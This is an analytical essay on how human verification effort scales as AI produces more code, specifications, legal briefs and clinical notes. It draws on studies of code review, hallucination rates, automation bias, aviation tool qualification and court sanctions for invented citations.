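Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, tested specifications separately from programs. They asked six models to write specifications for the HumanEval problems in Rocq, the proof assistant used for CompCert. To test a specification, they inserted an input and its known right answer and had a model try to prove that the specification accepts the pair. They repeated this with many right answers, then with wrong answers from deliberately broken programs, to find specifications that were too loose.

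Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with specifications that passed for 28.05% of the problems. Even specifications that experts had written and reviewed passed for only 30.49% when the same model looked for the proofs. Yang and colleagues point out that a successful proof is good evidence that a specification is right, but a failed one may mean that the specification is wrong or that the model couldn't find the proof. The 22% of Gemini's specifications that didn't compile were definite failures. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do much better.

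One way to catch mistakes would be to have two authors write a specification independently and a machine prove the two versions equivalent. For 29 problems, both the experts' specification and a model's had passed the tests. Gemini could prove only nine of these pairs equivalent. For three more, it proved that one specification implies the other but not the reverse, and the researchers read those pairs and found them equivalent. So for now, a person may have to compare the two versions, which takes longer than reading one.

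A specification that compiles can also be wrong in ways that are hard to see. In one problem, the program must return the longest string in a list, or the first such string if there is a tie. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote a specification that looks reasonable but contradicts itself when the same longest string appears twice, so no program that handles such a list can satisfy it. Mistakes of this kind mostly waste time. A specification that is too loose is worse, because a wrong program can pass.

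The experts spent several person-weeks on their 164 specifications. Even three 40-hour weeks would come to about 44 minutes for each short function. One function, which sorts every third element of a list and leaves the others in place, takes about three lines of Python, but its specification takes 14 lines of Rocq. For programs this small, reading the code would be quicker. Having a model write the specification removes most of the writing time, but a person still has to notice problems like the contradiction in Claude's version.

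### Approving behaviour in plain English

Yuan and colleagues designed a system for people who can't read formal specifications or code. It translates a generated Python program into structured English, mostly by fixed rules, to keep the description faithful to the program. A model then compares the description with the user's request and asks about lines that may not match, such as whether the user really wants to discard incomplete records. The system treats the user's answers as additions to the specification and corrects the program to fit them. Automatic tools also look for violations of the properties the user has approved.

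In tests with GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, this raised the share of correct programs from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%, depending on the model and the tasks. But the user in these tests was a language model that could see a correct solution, which a real user with latent preferences would not have.

Yuan and colleagues also ran a small study with eight people, four of them professional programmers and four with little programming experience. Each person worked on eight tasks that the model had initially got wrong, using each of four tools on two tasks. The new system noticeably slowed people down on short tasks. On longer tasks, the tools that were faster than the new system left more programs wrong, and those with similar accuracy took longer. The share of programs that ended up correct fell between the shares for the two models tested with simulated users. With only 16 trials per tool, these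 comparisons are rough.

The number of questions is a first indication of how specification effort grows. The longer tasks involved reproducing trading strategies from finance papers. The program lengths in the table are calculated from the reported number of questions per line.

| Model | Short tasks | Finance tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8 questions for about 39 lines | 86 questions for about 326 lines |
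| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2.9 questions for about 29 lines | 11.6 questions for about 219 lines |

With GPT-5.4, programs about eight times as long led to almost ten times as many questions, slightly worse than linear growth. With DeepSeek, programs about seven and a half times as long led to only four times as many, which looks sub-linear. But DeepSeek may have overlooked more problems, since 66.2% of its final programs were correct on a harder subset of the short tasks, compared with 91.9% for GPT-5.4. For both models, more than half of the questions led to a change in the code, so the extra questions from GPT-5.4 were not mostly false alarms. Two lengths are too few to establish a trend, especially since the longer tasks were of a different kind.

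### The missing measurement

To settle the matter, researchers would have to record the minutes people spend on specifications in projects of different sizes, such as 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 lines of code. Effort grows linearly if each tenfold increase in code takes ten times as many minutes, and with the square root of the code's length if it takes about three times as many. Hickey's planned line counts would be easier to collect, but they can't replace these time records.

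The count should include the time people spend revising a specification after seeing the program work, because that is when latent preferences appear. Researchers would also need to track how many later faults come from the specification. Otherwise a team could seem to save time on large projects by approving specifications carelessly or approving ones that promise less. Researchers should report ports and optimizations separately from new products, since there is good reason to expect the time to grow differently. A project's version history already records the size of its code and specifications, but somebody would have to log people's time during the work.

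## What reviewers do when output grows

Few projects log the time people spend on specifications, but many companies keep records of who reviewed which code. These records show what happens to checking when AI lets people produce several times as much code. If checking grows more slowly than output, reviewers may have found better ways to check, or they may be checking less thoroughly.

### One company's code reviews

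In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at the company and 196,212 *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they are added to a program. The company put no limit on spending on its two main AI tools, Cursor and Claude Code. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level.

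The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The table shows roughly what these shares mean for a company that started with 100 pull requests.

| | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |
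| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 | 2.4 times |
| With a person's written comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19 | 260 | 14 times |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 | 9 times |

Measured by written comments, human effort grew more slowly than the number of pull requests, roughly as its square root. But most of this difference came from changes that people approved without comment or never looked at. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The records don't show how long anyone spent reading, so some of these approvals may have followed a careful review. But the median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so reviewers fell further behind than the number of pull requests suggests.

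The people who did review AI-authored changes don't seem to have rushed them. Compared with other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-authored ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval, though that time includes waiting for replies.

### What flat revert rates can show

A *revert* is a pull request that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one caused a problem. He and colleagues found that the share of reverts fell slightly, though it should have risen if less human review had let many more serious mistakes through. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Perhaps the human reviews that disappeared had not been catching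 many serious mistakes, or the AI reviewers caught them instead.

The results say less about how many errors reached users. If 2 of every 100 pull requests are reverts, a company with 310 pull requests has about six, so a flat share means three times as many failures. And developers revert a change only if somebody notices the problem. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a paper about overloaded reviewers, gives the number of missed errors as

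missed errors = *V* × *p* × (1 − *d*),

where *V* is the number of outputs, *p* the chance that an output contains an error, and *d* the chance that somebody detects it. Suppose 2% of changes are faulty and people notice 60% of the faults. Out of 1,000 changes, they notice 12 faults and miss 8. If the number of changes triples and people now notice only 20% of the faults, they still notice 12 but miss 48. A manager who counted only the faults that people noticed would see no change.

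Slow damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain, also doesn't show up in reverts. At this company, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times while total pull requests per developer grew 1.8 times. He and colleagues could not determine whether the extra fixes were for old faults or new ones.

### What reviewers say, and what happens in open source

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 others. Of those who had reviewed code before AI tools arrived, 56% said it had become harder to keep up and 22% said it had become easier. Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted had become more common for 47% and less common for 19%. Only about 9% of the people invited took part, and those struggling may have been more likely to answer.

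The interviews suggest one reason each review can now take more effort. Reviewers used to read a trusted colleague's code lightly, but that is risky if the colleague hasn't read it either. One developer now gives every pull request the scrutiny he would give an intern's.

There is also some evidence of better checking. In the survey, 71% said they now concentrated more on the purpose and design of a change, though interviewees said that the number of pull requests had partly forced this shift. If tools reliably caught the small mistakes, a person could approve the design of a 2,000-line change without reading every line, much as Hickey's engineers would approve a specification. But 54% of respondents said that AI reviewers missed important issues at least half the time. Most thought AI had made their own reviews better and faster, but those who used it for reviewing had slightly more trouble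 keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI.

Human review hasn't declined everywhere. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In mid-2025, over half of the AI-written changes they accepted had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, the usual figure for human-written changes.

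However, for 40% of the AI-written changes, only the developer who had asked the AI to write the code examined it. The equivalent figure for human-written changes was about 22%. AI-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. Agarwal and colleagues conclude from programmers' writings that AI's effect on review depends on a team's expertise and how it organises its work. The company's case fits this, since its managers had set a target for accepted changes but none for how carefully people read them.

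### Larger and faster reviews

Reviewers who read faster usually find less. The best evidence comes from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. Naito cites research showing that promoted examiners searched less and granted more patents than before, and that these patents were less valid on average. Since examiners should improve with experience, the loss of time is a plausible explanation.

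For software, the best-known figures come from a 2006 study of about 2,500 code reviews at Cisco. When reviewers read more than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. The study recommended reviewing no more than 400 lines at a time. Its publisher, SmartBear, sells code-review software, and reviewers may read simple code faster because it has fewer defects to find. As a rough guide, at 450 lines an hour, one person would need more than a year of full-time work to read the million lines that Claude added to Bun.

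AI assistance may not help reviewers catch what they miss when they work faster. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which reviewers with AI help raised more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones.

### Time spent checking AI drafts

In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-written reports on 24 cases. They rated the drafts about as good as their own work and changed only an estimated 8.3% of the text, but they reported no significant time savings. Because they were responsible for the reports, they had to verify all of the text to find the small part that needed changing. Reading time therefore still depends on the length of the text, even when better drafts reduce editing time.

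Those physicians estimated their own time. In a 2024 study at the University of California San Diego's health system, Ming Tai-Seale and colleagues used computer logs to measure how long physicians spent on patients' messages when an early GPT-based tool drafted replies. Physicians with access to the drafts spent about 22% longer reading and no less time replying, and their replies were about 18% longer.

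Doctors can save effort by checking less closely. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers from scratch, edited AI drafts directly for others, and told the model what to change in the rest. Giving instructions took less effort than editing but introduced errors. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) describes the same dilemma for messages to patients, where heavy editing cancels the benefit of a draft but light editing can let a poor one reach the patient.

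Developers' own estimates of the time they save can be badly wrong. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, now old models. The tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. This is a reason not to rely much on surveys in which reviewers say AI has sped up their work.

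METR published a follow-up in February 2026, using tools from the second half of 2025. Developers who had also been in the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both estimates were uncertain enough that a small slowdown was also possible. METR considered the results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back the tasks they most wanted it for. That probably made the tools look less useful than they were. Both trials timed whole tasks rather than checking alone, so they don't measure how checking time grows with output.

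### Why attention fails

People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it, which psychologists call *automation bias*. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The least experienced chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy also fell among the most experienced, but by less, from 82% to 46%.

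People also miss things more often when they rarely appear. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Volunteers who seldom found a tool gave up searching sooner, even though the tools were no harder to see.

People may therefore be less likely to catch each error when a model makes fewer of them. If readers of text behaved like Wolfe's volunteers, they would miss 350 of the 5,000 errors in one model's 10,000 claims, and 30 of the 100 errors in 10,000 claims from a better model. The better model is still much safer to use, but it makes one-fiftieth as many errors and readers would miss about one-twelfth as many. If it also led people to produce twelve times as much text, readers would miss about as many errors as before.

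Some inattention is a sensible response to the effort that checking takes. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues studied this in 2023 in five experiments, in which 731 people solved mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. On hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers if the AI's explanation made checking much easier than solving the maze themselves. They also accepted fewer when they were paid more for a right answer. Links to evidence may therefore help in two ways, by shortening each check and by making people more willing to do it.

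Checking also becomes less rewarding as models improve. At two minutes per claim, a person reads for an average of 3 hours 20 minutes per error if 1% of claims are wrong, and for more than 33 hours if 0.1% are. Someone who has found nothing for four working days has good reason to read faster, even if the next error is serious. An employer can counter this by planting errors and measuring how many the reviewers find, as Naito suggests for periodic audits.

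### Why firms use unchecked work

A firm can have the same incentive as a tired reviewer. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that AI makes many tasks cheap to automate long before it makes the results cheap to check. In their model, the cost of verifying a task is

*w* × *t* / *S*,

where *w* is the verifier's wage, *t* is the time until the truth about the result comes out, and *S* is the verifier's experience. This time ranges from milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches to years for a bad investment. Experienced people check faster but cost more, so checking becomes more expensive if their wages rise faster than their speed.

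A firm automates a task when the AI costs less than a person, and verifies the result when checking costs less than the firm is willing to pay for safety. If the AI is cheaper but checking costs too much, the firm makes more money by using unchecked work. Suppose a firm sells a report for $50, a model writes it for $1, and a careful check costs $30. An unchecked report causes $100 of harm on average, but the firm pays only $10 of that and its customers bear the rest. The firm makes $19 on a checked report and $39 on an unchecked one, so a competitor that skips the check can charge less. If the firm had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $51 on each unchecked report, so it would check.

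Catalini and colleagues therefore want the law to make firms bear more of this cost. Catalini says in an interview with Murray for *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* that limits on automation would be unlikely to last because of competition.

The model also predicts a shortage of people who can check the output. Experts learn to recognise mistakes by doing routine work, and if AI takes over that work, fewer beginners will become experts. The survey by Newman and colleagues gives this some support, since 62% of reviewers agreed that their exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring than before, and 19% disagreed.

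The paper does not test this theory against data on how firms behave. It also assumes that unverified work adds nothing to useful output, which is too pessimistic. By April 2026, people at the company that He and colleagues studied had stopped reviewing about a third of its pull requests, and most of that code was apparently good enough to keep. The incentive to skip checks should be weaker there than in the $50 example, because a software company has to fix its own faulty code and may lose customers over it. The incentive should be strongest where the harm falls on strangers or takes years to appear.

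### Limiting what enters review

An organisation that doesn't want to check less can instead limit the amount of work it accepts for review. Naito proposes this for patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone can submit work and AI makes submissions cheap to write. Careful review is possible only if

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*,

where *V* is the number of submissions in a given period, *L* is the reviewer time each one needs, and *C* is the total reviewer time available. If the load on the left grows by a fixed percentage every year and the capacity on the right by a fixed number of hours, the load eventually exceeds the capacity.

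If the load grows 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers once postpones that moment by only 2.6 years. A permanent 95% cut in the load, which would be extraordinary, would delay it by 11.4 years. Halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time that remains, so Naito favours limits on how fast submissions can grow.

The proposal has these parts:

1. The institution fixes the number of hours its reviewers spend on review, for example 100 a week. Unfinished work waits, so reviewers don't have to rush.
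2. Each person, after proving their identity, may submit only a certain number of items in each period.
3. A program estimates how much work a submission will take by counting features such as a patent application's claims, pages and references. It divides each count by the typical number, treats any result below 1 as 1, and multiplies the results.
4. Anyone who exceeds the limits must pay for each extra submission with their own time.

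An application with twice the typical number of claims, pages and references scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If the threshold is 1 and the basic wait is two hours, the applicant must spend 16 hours at an office that checks identity. The program does not measure the application's quality, because an AI could judge it wrongly and a person would use up the reviewing time that the limit protects. Naito uses the waiting rule only to show that such a system is possible, and does not recommend it in this form. The wait would be especially hard on people with disabilities and those who live far from an office.

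In simulations, combining the limits on submissions with the score kept the load within capacity for a median of three years longer than adding reviewers alone. The advantage disappeared in most runs if applicants learned to get around the score within about six years. Naito chose the ranges for the simulation's inputs without data from a working system, so the three-year figure is not a forecast. Even with both measures, half of the demand in the median run exceeded capacity by year 10, and over 90% did by year 20, when most submissions would be queued or turned away.

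Simpler limits already exist. In 2026, the preprint server arXiv began limiting each person to two submissions a month. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 18% of developers had used or seen a rule that blocks pull requests above a certain size. Such a rule makes each review easier, but authors can split a large change into several small ones, which leaves the total amount of code the same.

A cap stops human effort from growing only by limiting how much output is accepted. Each claim still takes as long to check, so checking is still linear, and the user gives up extra output to keep the same guarantee. A company may find a cap easier to adopt than a patent office would, since it decides how much its own staff submit. He et al. recommend a less restrictive policy, in which a company sets targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, alongside its output targets, and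 decides in advance which changes can skip human review.

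## Why critical uses still require checking

A company that decides in advance which outputs can skip human review needs a rule for deciding. On cost alone, a claim is worth checking when

*p* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the probability that the claim is wrong, *L* is the loss it would cause if it were wrong, and *c* is the cost of checking it.

Suppose a law firm has a model draft a brief. Checking one citation costs $25 of a junior lawyer's time, and a citation to a case that doesn't exist costs the firm $20,000 in penalties, extra work and lost business. If each citation has a 0.5% chance of being false, skipping a check costs $100 on average, so the firm should check. If the chance is 0.1%, skipping a check costs $20 on average, and the firm would save money by not checking. The break-even point is 0.125%, or one false citation in 800.

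When many claims are similar, the rule is to check all of them or none. The firm checks every citation while the error rate is above one in 800, so its effort grows in proportion to the number of citations, and it stops checking once a better model brings the rate below that. A sufficiently accurate model could therefore stop checking effort from growing without sampling, flags or proofs.

But the firm may have good reason to check even when its error rate is below the break-even point. The $20,000 doesn't include the loss to the client, who might lose the case. If that loss brings the total to $200,000, the break-even point falls to one in 8,000. The rule also assumes that every false citation costs the same. A firm that files 20,000 citations a year with an error rate of 0.1% would file 20 false ones. At $20,000 each, they would cost $400,000, less than the $500,000 it would take to check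 everything. But judges and clients who had heard about the first few would react much more harshly to the rest. The firm also has to know that its error rate is below even the original break-even point of one in 800. By the rule of three, that takes about 2,400 checked citations without a false one.

A duty to check may not depend on the error rate. Courts can penalise a lawyer for a false citation, however unlikely the error was.

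### How often current models are wrong

Researchers have measured error rates far above one in 800 on difficult legal and medical questions. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, had models answer 950 questions about law, medicine, research and coding, along with follow-up questions from another model. Outside coding, a program looked up the sources the models cited and counted a claim as wrong if the source didn't exist or didn't support it. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with about 30% of its claims wrong when it could search the web and 60% when it couldn't. A common error was citing a suitable source but inventing details that weren't in it.

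These rates are high partly because the questions are about little-known details. Fan and colleagues mention that GPT-5 family models got only about 1% of claims wrong on an older test about well-documented topics, even without searching. The checking program also agreed with people only 88% of the time about whether a source supported a claim. Claude Opus 4.5 dates from late 2025, and newer models may do better. But even if only 1% of citations were wrong, a $25 check of a citation would prevent $200 of losses on average.

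Specialised tools make mistakes too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still produced false or unsupported answers 17–33% of the time. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a test of systems that search the web and write long reports. The best scored 68% for factual accuracy and 65% for citation quality.

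*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compared AI-written conclusions with published systematic reviews. Depending on the system, 94% to 100% of the conclusions contained at least one claim that the review didn't support. Some of these claims may be true, since a review doesn't cover everything, but a clinician would have to check them elsewhere.

Newer models don't always make fewer errors. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested how often models recommend software packages that don't exist. The five models it tested invented 3.6–5.0% of the packages they named, and the best of them had almost the same rate as the best model from 2024. The five did not include the strongest models of 2026.

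The share of claims that are wrong seems to rise as an output gets longer, at least at first. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* asked GPT-4o, now an old model, for answers of 100 to 500 words. The share of unsupported facts rose from about 5.5% to 9.5% in biographies, and from 1.9% to 3.1% in descriptions of other subjects. To test whether early mistakes caused later ones, the researchers put an error into the first sentence of each biography and had the model continue. The remaining sentences were about as accurate as they were without the error. Accuracy fell more when the model kept writing about one subject than when it covered several, probably because it ran out of facts it could recall reliably.

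*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) gives more weight to earlier mistakes, finding that they affect the accuracy of what follows. It also finds that length has a separate effect that levels off early. Fan and colleagues also saw more errors later in a conversation, which they attribute to models building on earlier errors. If the error rate rises for a while and then levels off, the number of errors in a very long report grows roughly in proportion to its length.

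Longer outputs are also more likely to contain at least one error. When models described chest X-rays in *HalluCXR* (2026), about 35% of responses with 173 to 413 characters contained something invented, compared with 97% of those with 1,881 characters or more. If every character had the same chance of starting an error, the rate at 1,881 characters would be about 93%, so most of the difference comes from the extra text.

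The length of the material a model reads also matters. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) asked models about things that were not in the documents they were given. With documents of about 32,000 tokens, seven of 35 models invented an answer less than 10% of the time. At 200,000 tokens, no model stayed below 10%. This matters for a lawyer who gives a model a long case file, even if the answer is a single sentence.

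### How long a good record must be

A user may have to check a great many documents without finding a harmful mistake before they can reasonably stop checking a model's output. Suppose a hospital wants to be 95% sure that at most one document in 100,000 is harmful. By the rule of three, it would have to check about 300,000 documents and find none harmful. At ten minutes each, that would take 50,000 hours, or six months' work for about 50 people.

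Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give a formula for someone who starts with no opinion about how reliable a program is. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance that the program runs for another *t* hours without one is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000. By the same reasoning, a user needs 99,000 past documents without a harmful mistake to have a 99% chance that the next 1,000 will contain none.

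Littlewood and Strigini wrote about requirements such as less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours in civil aircraft. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, so the requirement is less excessive than it sounds.

Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated how long such testing would take in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a flight-control program has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Fixing bugs along the way doesn't help enough. For one program, they estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to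 appear. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 also warns that such high reliability is very hard to demonstrate through statistical testing.

Programs that rarely receive an input are an exception, because testers can quickly run through years' worth of inputs. Butler and Finelli calculated the expected time to the first failure when each test takes a tenth of a second.

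| How often the program receives an input | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| Ten times a second | 1.14 million years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | about 32 years |
| Once a day | 1.3 years |
| Once a month | 16 days |

Testing a model that drafts legal or medical documents takes human time, because somebody has to decide whether each test document is right. Such a model may therefore not belong near the bottom of the table, even if it drafts only a few documents a day and a computer could generate 300,000 test documents quickly. Looking back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) made a related point in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They wrote that faster computers had made much longer tests possible, so it now mattered more whether engineers could trust whatever judged the results.

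A new version of the model can make the old version's record useless. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how serious it might be. They see no way to regain confidence except another long run without failures. A new language model differs from the old one far more than a repaired program differs from the original.

The success of earlier versions is only weak evidence that a new one will be good. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, it will succeed the next time with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight good versions in a row, the ninth has a 90% chance of being good. They consider even this optimistic, because it assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones.

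One could object that a limit of one harmful document in 100,000 is stricter than anything people achieve. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about surgery, where people fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. If clinicians write one harmful document in 1,000, finding no harmful document among about 3,000 from the model is enough to show that it is no worse. Naito replies that in high-risk uses, the number of serious failures matters more than the rate, and that number can rise if people use a better model to write more. This reply is strong for court filings, which anyone can submit, but weaker for hospitals because, as Naito concedes, the number of patients limits the amount of diagnostic work.

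### Compilers and qualified tools

Compilers are the best counterexample to the need for checking. Engineers run compiled machine code on aircraft without reading every line, and their effort doesn't grow with the length of the code.

Aviation has detailed rules about when engineers can rely on a tool in this way. In *AC 20-115D* (2017), the FAA asks companies to meet the objectives in DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, and in DO-330, which covers the tools used to make it. EASA gives closely matching guidance for Europe in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*. If engineers use a tool to replace or reduce a required step and nobody verifies its output, the tool needs *qualification*, meaning evidence that it is fit for its job on a particular aircraft system.

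Most aviation compilers don't go through this process. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) explains that engineers test the finished program, which also checks the compiler's output. Practice may differ elsewhere, since *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) says that safety-critical code in general calls for a qualified compiler. The aviation example doesn't show that people can leave an output unchecked, because engineers still test it even though they don't need to read it.

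A program that turns engineers' diagrams into source code is a better counterexample. If a failure of the software could be catastrophic and nobody compares the code with the diagrams, the generator needs the highest level of qualification, which has 76 objectives. According to AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215*, the rules for tools were based on those for airborne software, so building such a generator takes similar care. Another paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software adds that the tools used to build or verify the generator may need qualification too. Qualification is meant to give confidence "at least equivalent" to that of the process the tool replaces, according to DO-178C as quoted in LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*. Once the generator is qualified, engineers can use any amount of its code without comparing it with the diagrams.

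*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains why language models don't fit these rules. Engineers can trace each requirement for an ordinary program to a design and then to the code that implements it. A language model's behaviour comes from its training and its weights, which no requirements document specifies, so the link between requirements and behaviour is only statistical. The model may also answer the same request differently each time, so repeating a test doesn't necessarily repeat the result. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* adds that every new version would need to be qualified again, which is slow and expensive.

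Variation between answers is the easiest of these problems to reduce, because a developer can set a model to choose its most likely output every time. But a small change in the wording of a request could still produce a different program. Requests in ordinary English also leave choices open, whereas a diagram in an engineering tool has a defined meaning.

Under the aviation rules, engineers can still use an unqualified model, for example to write flight software, if they independently review its output or verify it with a qualified tool. Advocates of machine-checked proofs propose something similar. Companies might also try to qualify an AI checker. A tool that can miss errors but can't introduce them usually needs only the lowest level of qualification, which has 14 objectives and requires no evidence about how the tool was developed. But the company would still have to show that the checker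 works reliably, and the AI checkers that researchers have tested miss far too many errors for that.

Aviation therefore doesn't require a person to check every item, but it does require much more than general oversight.

### False citations in court

Lawyers have no equivalent of a qualified tool, because whoever signs a court filing is responsible for its citations. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material an AI made up. It had about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 1,398 in early May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill. It grew by about five cases a day. The database can't be used to calculate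 an error rate, because it covers only what courts noticed and nobody knows how many filings used AI.

Many of the fines are small. In April 2026, a federal court in California ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 over three invented cases. Charlotin lists the tool involved as one LexisNexis sells for legal work. If the fine were the only loss, a $25 check would be worthwhile only when more than 1% of citations were false.

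Other penalties are much heavier. The same month, Alabama's Supreme Court ordered a lawyer to pay $17,200 over five invented cases and three false quotations, restricted the lawyer's filings, and referred the matter to the bar. In a Georgia case involving a prosecutor and a judge, the state's Supreme Court threw out the trial court's order and imposed a six-month suspension from appearing before it. In Quebec, a court annulled an arbitrator's decision because it relied on cases that didn't exist. The people whose cases were affected bore part of the loss, though they may have had no part in the mistake.

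False citations are also unusually likely to be discovered, because the opposing side has a strong incentive to look for them. In Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey describes a motion that Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York law firm, filed with invented citations. The firm's own review missed the errors, but opposing lawyers found them.

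Some courts require lawyers to check every citation, so checking a sample isn't enough, however low the model's error rate. UNC Law Library reports that one US state has changed its court rules to require that filings verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". Frey mentions that a federal judge in Texas requires lawyers to certify that they have verified any AI-drafted language through traditional legal research.

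Professional duties are more flexible for other legal work. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) says that how much verification is needed depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts may not have to read every contract if the tool has already proved accurate on a smaller set. Sub-linear checking is therefore acceptable for some legal work, but a lawyer who relies on an earlier test still has to consider whether the new contracts resemble those tested.

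### The verification-value paradox

Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that these duties often make the net value of using AI in legal practice negligible, because any gain in efficiency brings a correspondingly greater need to verify the output by hand. He suggests in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025) that clients may sue over mistakes in AI-generated advice. He compares this with Deloitte's partial refund to the Australian government for a report with alleged AI errors.

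Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that the argument is not based on new empirical evidence, and that lawyers can use AI for parts of a case other than legal research. A discussion of the paradox in Law Journal Newsletters (2026) also distinguishes low-stakes tasks, where verification takes little effort, from core legal work, where it takes a lot.

The need to check limits the gain from AI but doesn't necessarily cancel it. Suppose a lawyer needs 20 hours to research and write a brief, or eight hours to check one that a model drafts in a few minutes. The model saves almost 12 hours. A faster model would save hardly any more time, because the eight hours of checking would remain. The gain disappears only if checking takes about as long as doing the work. This could happen if the model cites unfamiliar cases that the lawyer has to read, when an experienced lawyer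 would have cited cases they already knew.

Frey makes a similar calculation for the whole economy, subtracting the time people spend checking from the time they save. He cites a large study of customer support in which AI raised productivity by about 14% on average, and suggests that AI helped partly because standardised answers are easy to evaluate. This supports Yuvaraj's view that checking matters, but also shows that the net value can be positive.

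### Signing clinical notes

Many doctors now have an AI system listen to an appointment and draft the note for the patient's record. Under Medicare's signature guidance in the US, the clinician must sign the entry to confirm it, much as with a human scribe. In its 2025 guidance on these systems, NHS England also expects clinicians to review the draft.

A clinician who signs a note is responsible for every statement in it, but the signature doesn't prove that anyone read the note closely. Attention can lapse when most drafts are right, and the hospital's records may show only that somebody approved the note.

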